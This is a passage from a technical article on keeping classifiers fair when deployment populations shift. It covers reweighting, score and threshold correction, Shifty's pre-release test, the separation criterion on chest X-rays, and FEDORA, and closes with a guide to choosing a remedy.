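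But such a correction might not have been enough in Colombia, because the images also changed. If an unfamiliar number or style of photographs made some conditions harder to recognise in older patients, weighting by age and condition would not fix the problem. The tests detected both kinds of change but did not establish which one caused the gap. The evidence on the number of photographs is also limited, since it comes from 61 cases in one population and 18 in the other.

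Schrouff and colleagues tested 27 categories, so they had to apply a strict threshold to each one to avoid false alarms. The results are good evidence that three conditions changed in prevalence, but they don't show that the other 24 stayed the same.

This study used no fairness constraint and did not adjust the training data. It started with an ordinary model that happened to perform similarly across groups, and the similarity didn't last. The result is relevant to the assumptions behind Roh's procedure. By the same standard, the change from Adult to ACSIncome was also compound, since the share of men, the base rates and probably the features all changed.

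### Other wards and other hospitals

Patient populations can differ even within the same hospital. In their second example, Schrouff and colleagues used records from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They trained a model on 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units to predict their outcomes, then tested it on 10,442 patients in the two cardiac units. Fairness did not transfer in this case either. The comparison is realistic because more than half of US hospitals with intensive care have a single unit for all critically ill patients, while others separate them, and a risk score developed in one kind of hospital may be used in the other.

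*On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (Yang, 2023) comes closer to testing whether a fairness correction survives a change in population. It examines whether models use demographic information as a shortcut when they classify four diseases. It then applies five existing methods for removing such shortcuts and measures performance and fairness on the original dataset and at five external hospitals. The methods could close the fairness gaps on the original data, but the improvement often disappeared at the other hospitals. The methods also worsened some other important measures, which led the researchers to question whether removing the shortcuts was worthwhile.

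These results don't count directly against adjusting the data to a new population. Removing a shortcut is meant to stop a model from using the link between group and disease anywhere, whereas Roh's first step adjusts the data to match the link at one site. But the study shows why success on the original data is weak evidence of fairness elsewhere. The hospitals could differ in their patients, scanners and labels all at once, and correcting one source of unfairness leaves the others in place.

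An, Che and colleagues found in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* that fairness was harder to preserve when the domain changed, as when images come from a new source, than when only the proportions of subgroups changed. Adjusting the proportions of the four combinations of sensitive attribute and label addresses the easier problem, a change in subgroup proportions.

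### Limiting the damage in advance

Sometimes a team has no data from the deployment population but can say roughly how different it might be. For this situation, Chen, Raab and colleagues examine in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* how unfair a predictor can become if it is fair on its original population and the new one differs by no more than a given amount. The shift might come from errors in the training data, a changing environment, or people adapting their behaviour to the predictor.

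A simple case shows how such a bound works. Suppose the stable features assumption holds and neither group's base rate will move by more than B. A group's positive rate can then change by at most B × (TPR − FPR). For a better-than-chance classifier that satisfies parity in training, the parity gap in deployment is therefore at most

B × [(TPR₁ − FPR₁) + (TPR₀ − FPR₀)].

For the parity classifier in the running example, the differences are 0.525 and 0.575. If B is 0.1, the gap can be at most 0.11. The gap reached this limit when one base rate fell by 0.1 and the other rose by 0.1. If both had risen by 0.1, the gap would have been 0.005. The bound is therefore valid for the worst case but can be far above the actual gap, and a team that relied on it might reject a model that would have been fair.

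The bound is also only as reliable as its assumption. Between Adult and ACSIncome, the base rates rose by about 0.14 for men and 0.18 for women, so B would be 0.18. A classifier with a TPR − FPR of 0.5 in both groups would then have a parity gap of at most 0.18. FairBatch without the adjustment had a gap of about 0.25, which would fit within the bound only if TPR − FPR averaged about 0.7, a high value for logistic regression on this task. A team that correctly predicted the change in both base rates could still have underestimated how unfair the model would become.

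Chen and colleagues address how far fairness can deteriorate, but not whether adjusting the training data would prevent it. Of these studies, only the income experiment by Roh and colleagues combines an adjustment for the deployment link with a fairness constraint and tests the result on a population the researchers hadn't resampled.

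## Other remedies when the link has changed or is unknown

Many teams can't adjust the training data, either because they can't retrain the model or because they have neither a labelled deployment sample nor a credible range for the deployment value of c. A team that bought its model from a vendor may have only the scores, and a team about to launch in a new country may have no deployment data. Other methods need less data or less access to the model, but they rely on further assumptions or suit only some fairness measures.

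### Correcting scores and thresholds after training

Asiaee and Aryan leave the model alone and change how its scores lead to decisions. Their method requires a calibrated model, deployment records with features and group but no labels, and each person's group at decision time. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each group's base rate in deployment from the unlabelled records, using EM or BBSE.
2. Correct every score for the new base rate.
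3. For each of a range of positive rates, find the threshold in each group that gives that share of the group a positive prediction.
4. Keep the positive rate with the lowest estimated error rate.

The correction in step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. If a group's base rate moves from b to b′, let w₁ = b′/b and w₀ = (1 − b′)/(1 − b). A score of p then becomes

p′ = w₁p / [w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)p].

The correction multiplies the odds by w₁/w₀, which in the running example is 0.667 for group 1 and 1.714 for group 0. In the training data for the earlier medical test example, a person in group 0 who tests positive has a 43% chance of being ill. The correction raises this to 56%, so the classifier now labels the person positive at a threshold of 0.5. Without retraining, the classifier's predictions now match the test result in both groups, which is the most accurate rule in deployment.

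Step 3 is a simple search, because raising a threshold can only lower a group's positive rate. When scores take few distinct values, as with the medical test, there may be no threshold that gives exactly the right positive rate, and some decisions then have to be random. Step 4 needs no deployment labels either. A group's error rate is b′ × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b′) × FPR, and under the stable features assumption the TPR and FPR come from the training data.

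On the resampled Adult data, the method nearly eliminated the parity gap:

| Deployment base rates | Accuracy before | Parity gap before | Accuracy after | Parity gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.25 | 85.5% | 0.149 | 85.0% | 0.004 |
| 0.15, 0.40 | 84.6% | 0.189 | 82.1% | 0.013 |
| 0.08, 0.45 | – | 0.216 | 80.6% | 0.006 |

Accuracy fell by 0.5 points when the base rates differed by 0.05, and by 2.5 points when they differed by 0.25. Most of this loss probably comes from enforcing parity, which lowers accuracy more when the base-rate gap is larger.

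In a test on synthetic data, choosing thresholds for equal positive rates produced nearly all of the full method's reduction in the parity gap. The base rates of the two groups swapped, from 0.3 and 0.5 in training to 0.5 and 0.3 in deployment. The unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.106, and the full method reduced it to 0.020. Choosing the thresholds without correcting the scores reduced it to 0.023, with the same accuracy of 81%. The difference of 0.003 is far smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.015.

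The correction preserves the ranking of people within a group. If the corrected and uncorrected versions each mark 40% of a group positive, they mark the same people. The correction helps only with choosing that percentage and estimating how accurate the result will be.

A team that wants demographic parity can therefore count positive predictions in deployment and adjust the thresholds until the groups' rates match. This doesn't require labels, base rates or the stable features assumption. If a new scanner raised the scores in one group, the count would reflect that too. But the thresholds must come from deployment data. In the synthetic test, thresholds that equalized positive rates in the training population would have left a gap of roughly 0.2.

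Achieving parity worsened the other fairness measures. The equalized-odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in predictive parity rose from 0.14 to 0.23. The original model had treated similar evidence in nearly the same way in both groups, while the new thresholds set a different standard for each. Tuning the thresholds on labelled deployment data instead improved accuracy only slightly, to 81.8%, with a slightly larger parity gap of 0.037.

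Separate thresholds may also be illegal. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* notes that some laws prohibit using race or sex in hiring decisions. A model that uses group membership only during training may avoid that problem.

### When weighting and correcting give the same scores

Reweighting the training data to match the deployment base rates can produce the same scores, in large samples, as correcting the scores after training. As with reweighing, the weights multiply the odds of a positive label in each group by W₁/W₀, the ratio of the weights on positive and negative cases. The correction formula multiplies the odds by w₁/w₀. The two ratios are equal because the training weights W differ from w only by the change in the group's size, which is the same factor for positive and negative cases. In the running example the group sizes don't change, so w₁ and w₀ equal the earlier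 training weights for a target of 0.2.

The two routes lead to the same scores if:

- the weights match both base rates, and not only c
- the model receives group membership as an input
- the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, with no penalty on its coefficients
- the training set is large.

The equivalence can extend to the fairness step. Menon and Williamson's rule for the best classifier under a parity penalty depends on the probability that a person belongs to group 1. When group membership is an input to the model, that probability is either 0 or 1, so the rule is a separate threshold for each group. Training with a perfect parity constraint on the reweighted data then has the same target classifier as choosing group thresholds on the corrected scores.

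The correction is more convenient when the conditions hold, since a team can repeat it every month without retraining. When they fail, the choice between correction and weighting matters. If the model may not use group membership, the team can't apply a correction that depends on it, but can still train on weighted data. A model that is too simple for the task, such as logistic regression where the true relationship is curved, will fit some people badly. Weighting improves the fit where the deployment population has more people, while the correction leaves the fit unchanged. In small samples the correction has the advantage, because weighting can let a few records dominate the training.

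### Testing a model before release

Sometimes a team needs evidence before launch that a model will be fair. Shifty, the algorithm introduced in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, returns a model only if it passes a statistical test of fairness in the shifted population. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The user specifies a fairness limit, a confidence level and either the new population proportions or an interval for each. Shifty then:

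1. trains a candidate model on part of the data, minimizing its estimated deployment error plus a penalty for models likely to fail the test
2. weights the remaining records to match the deployment proportions
3. calculates an upper confidence limit for the model's unfairness, using the worst case within the intervals if the proportions are uncertain
4. returns the model if that limit is acceptable.

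Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that the false positive rate among women is below 20%, and the candidate model's measured rate is 17%. Without any shift, the upper limit is the measured rate plus about 1.65 standard errors. If the test data contain 400 women with negative labels, the limit is 20.1% and the model fails. With 600, it is 19.5% and the model passes. Uneven weights or wide intervals raise the limit, so the test requires more data when the shift is large or poorly known.

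Whether Shifty covers a changed link depends on how the user describes the shift. The method assumes that the distribution of one attribute, T, changes while everything else stays the same among people with the same value of T. If T is the sensitive attribute, the groups' base rates can't change, but they can if T is another attribute, such as district. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women in one district have a positive label, and 40% of both sexes do in another. If half of each sex lives in each district, c is 0.2. If 90% of each sex lives in the first, c is 0.36, although the rates within each district haven't changed.

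T could also stand for the four combinations of label and group. The method's assumption then becomes the stable features assumption, and the shift can be any change in the four-cell table.

The fairness guarantee holds only if the true proportions lie within the user's intervals, and the version based on Student's t-test is exact only for normally distributed data. The original experiments used resampled data from Adult and from Brazilian university entrance exams. They supported the guarantee, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy with enough training data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with the original code after small adjustments. Their results also supported the guarantee but could not confirm that it comes without a loss of accuracy.

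Roh and colleagues compared Shifty with their own method, using FairBatch for training in both cases. They gave Shifty the exact test distribution. The disparities for demographic parity were:

| Method | Synthetic data | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FairBatch alone | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| FairBatch with Shifty | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| FairBatch on adjusted data | 0.003 | 0.027 |

Both methods improved on FairBatch alone. On COMPAS they were almost equal, at 0.029 and 0.027, with about the same accuracy. The gap was much wider on the synthetic data, and on COMPAS it widened when the models had to meet demographic parity and equalized odds together (0.162 against 0.130). Roh and colleagues explain that Shifty selected among models trained on the original data, while their method trained a new model on better data.

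The comparison tests only part of Shifty, because it chooses among finished FairBatch models, whereas the original algorithm accounts for the shift when it trains its candidate. The comparison also measures average disparity, but Shifty is meant to prevent the release of an unfair model. A team could adjust the training data first and then use Shifty to test the resulting model before release.

### Training for every possible link

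If nobody knows what the link will be, a team can try to train a model whose performance doesn't depend on it. Makar and D'Amour show when equalized odds achieves this. They study "anti-causal" prediction, in which the label and the group cause the features. For example, pneumonia and sex both affect how a chest X-ray looks, but the X-ray causes neither. They consider all populations that differ in the link between pneumonia and sex but have the same overall rate of pneumonia.

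Their criterion, separation, strengthens equalized odds by requiring the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups among people with the same label. Equalized odds keeps the overall error rate constant when only the link changes. Separation also keeps other losses constant, including those that depend on the scores.

They also prove a result in the other direction, under the further assumption that the features contain a part that reflects the disease and is independent of sex once the diagnosis is known. The best model with constant risk then uses only that part and satisfies separation.

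In the medical example, that part is the test result. A model that follows the test in both groups has the same error rate whatever the link is, but in the training population it is 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model that also uses group membership.

This approach conflicts with demographic parity. When the base rates differ, the best constant-risk model gives higher average scores to the group where illness is more common.

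The assumptions suit some medical images but not every task. Environmental risk factors cause cardiovascular disease, so a model that predicts the disease from them is predicting an effect from its causes, and the relationship between fairness and robustness is different in that case. Heart conditions also look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so if age is the sensitive attribute, the features may contain no part that reflects the disease the same way in both groups.

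### The pneumonia test

Makar and D'Amour tested these ideas on 21,232 chest X-ray studies from the CheXpert dataset, each showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. They removed many healthy women from the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. The base rates of pneumonia were therefore about 79% for women and 5% for men, a far stronger link than in the running example. They then built six test sets with c ranging from about −0.75 to 0.87 and pneumonia in 30% of cases.

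They compared an ordinary neural network with three networks penalized for differences between the sexes. The penalty used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The first network's penalty compared men and women overall, which encourages demographic parity. The second's compared them separately among the ill and among the healthy, which targets separation directly. The third network applied Kamiran and Calders's weights first, and its penalty then compared men and women overall.

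The ordinary network performed best on data like its training data, but it got worse quickly as the link weakened and then reversed, because it had learned to use sex as a shortcut. The version that encouraged demographic parity overcompensated and learned the opposite association. It had a smaller parity gap than the weighted version, but its performance varied more across the test sets.

The weighted version depended least on sex. It performed worse than the ordinary network on data like the training data, but better where the link differed most. Surprisingly, it also had smaller equalized-odds violations than the version designed to enforce separation directly, partly because of batch size. A batch of 64 X-rays contained about 19 pneumonia cases, only about two of them in men, so the direct version's comparison of men and women among ill patients was very noisy. The weighted version used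 the whole batch for one comparison.

Weights can also be noisy. Here each man with pneumonia counted 6.6 times. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the direct penalty on training and validation data. If the two values differ greatly, the weighted version is probably better.

Removing the link from the training data can therefore help with equalized odds, although it usually made demographic parity worse in Roh and colleagues' tests. The pneumonia test used resampled data, so it doesn't show whether the method would work in a hospital with different scanners.

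### Learning from several training domains

A team with data from several places or periods can use the differences between them to prepare for another change. Zhao and colleagues designed FEDORA for image data in which both the style and the link between group and label change. It first trains a network to split each image into three parts: a semantic part related to the label, a sensitive part related to the group, and a style part specific to the domain. A second network reconstructs the image from these parts.

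To create a new training image, FEDORA keeps the semantic part and its label but draws the style and sensitive parts at random. A small classifier assigns the new image to a group. The synthetic images thus have varied styles and no fixed link between group and label. The main classifier then minimizes the sum of three terms:

- its prediction error on the original images
- the difference between its predictions for each original image and the synthetic version
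- its demographic parity gap on the original and synthetic images.

The weights on the last two terms rise during training as long as the terms exceed set tolerances.

The researchers tested FEDORA by leaving out one domain at a time and training on the others. In FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 face images, the domains were seven racial categories, the sensitive attribute was gender, and the label was whether the person was at least 50. In a set of 90,000 photographs from Yahoo's YFCC100M collection, the domains were three periods, the sensitive attribute was whether the picture came from North America, and the label was indoor or outdoor. The table gives averages over the held-out domains, with a parity score of 1 meaning perfect parity:

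| Method | FairFace parity | FairFace accuracy | Photographs parity | Photographs accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 93.1% | 0.80 | 68.8% |
| Data adjusted for a changed link | 0.57 | 80.9% | 0.73 | 71.1% |
| FATDM, a rival method for new domains | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.84 | 80.2% |
| FEDORA | 0.70 | 93.4% | 0.92 | 83.1% |

FEDORA had the best average fairness and accuracy on both datasets. Its advantage over FATDM was clear on the photographs but small on FairFace, where the results also varied considerably between runs. On the held-out images of White people, its parity score was only 0.52, which is still unfair.

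The second row shows the method by Roh and colleagues. Its poor results are little evidence of how well adjusting data to a known link works, because the adjustment needs information about the target domain, which Zhao and colleagues assume is inaccessible during training. The adjustment also does not address image style. The method's accuracy on FairFace was 12 percentage points below that of ordinary training, which suggests that the model or the tuning caused much of the difference.

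FEDORA also differs from most of the methods discussed so far because Zhao and colleagues assume that P(y | x, z), the probability of the label given the features and group, is the same in every domain. Under the stable features assumption, a change in base rates normally changes this probability. In the medical example, a positive test in group 1 means an 82% chance of illness in training and 75% in deployment. Both assumptions can hold if the features determine the label. For example, a photograph usually shows whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. The assumptions are rarely compatible for loan defaults or future illness, where the features leave much uncertainty about the label.

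### Does distributional stability cover a changed link?

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* proposes that a model is fair if its prediction rates stay the same when the composition of the population changes. Whether this definition covers dependence shift depends on the fairness measure.

The version for demographic parity changes only the sizes of the groups and keeps the distribution of features and labels within each group fixed, so it doesn't cover a change in base rates. A stable overall positive rate can hide a violation when the link changes. In the running example, the classifier that satisfied parity in training marks 44% of the population positive before the shift and 44.25% after it, but the groups' positive rates move 11 percentage points apart.

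The version for equal opportunity does change the link. It varies group 1's share of the positive cases while keeping the overall label rate and P(x | y, z) fixed. In the running example, that share falls, and the same classifier has a lower TPR in group 1 than in group 0, so its overall TPR rises from about 71% to 74%. If the two groups had equal TPRs, the overall TPR would stay constant. Under these assumptions, changing the link doesn't alter either group's TPR, so a classifier that satisfied equal opportunity before the change would satisfy it afterward even without this remedy. The extra benefit is control over the overall TPR.

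The training method fits many models, each on data weighted to a different group composition, and combines their predictions. The combination has to keep the relevant rate close to a chosen target over the whole range of compositions. The method doesn't need deployment data or group membership at decision time.

In a test on US income data, the researchers trained models in California and applied them to 11 other states. Under demographic parity, their method kept the overall positive rate closer to the target than the alternatives did in every state, with generally similar or better accuracy. The rate still varied somewhat with the proportion of White residents, which the researchers attribute to differences between states other than group sizes. The test therefore supports using the method to control the overall positive rate, but not to correct for base rates that change within groups.

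### Choosing a remedy

A team should first identify the fairness measure it has to meet, because that determines whether the deployment link matters. It should then establish what data it can get from the deployment population and whether it is allowed to use group membership when making decisions.

| Fairness measure | Available from deployment | Group usable in decisions? | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
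| Demographic parity | Features and groups, with or without labels | Yes | Set a threshold for each group on deployment data |
| Demographic parity | Labels and groups | No | Match the training data to the deployment base rates, then train with a parity constraint |
| Demographic parity | Features and groups, no labels | No | Estimate the base rates from predictions, then adjust the data and retrain |
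| Demographic parity | Only a credible range for the base rates | No | Retrain for that range, then test the worst case before release |
| Equalized odds or equal opportunity | Nothing, but features are probably stable | No | Train with the matching constraint, and consider reweighing if some cells are small |
| Equalized odds or equal opportunity | Labels, features and groups, and features have changed | Yes | Measure the error rates again and reset the thresholds |

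If features have changed and the model can't use group membership, a team that wants equalized odds should retrain on labelled deployment data with that constraint. If the team has no such data but has several varied training domains, a method like FEDORA is worth trying for image tasks. The evidence for FEDORA concerns demographic parity, so the team would have to test equalized odds separately.

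Asiaee and Aryan consider predictive parity substantially more difficult to restore without deployment labels. A team that has labels should measure the share of positive predictions that are correct in each group and choose thresholds that make those shares equal. It should also check how many positive cases the model then misses in each group, since a stricter threshold can make positive predictions more reliable but miss more people who are ill.

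Auditing a model for fairness requires group membership, even if the model doesn't use it in decisions. A team with no group data from deployment can train for equalized odds with the groups recorded in its training data, but it can't check whether the model is still fair in use. If the team collected group membership for a few hundred people, separately from the decisions, it could compare the groups' positive rates directly. To check equalized odds, it would also need those people's labels.
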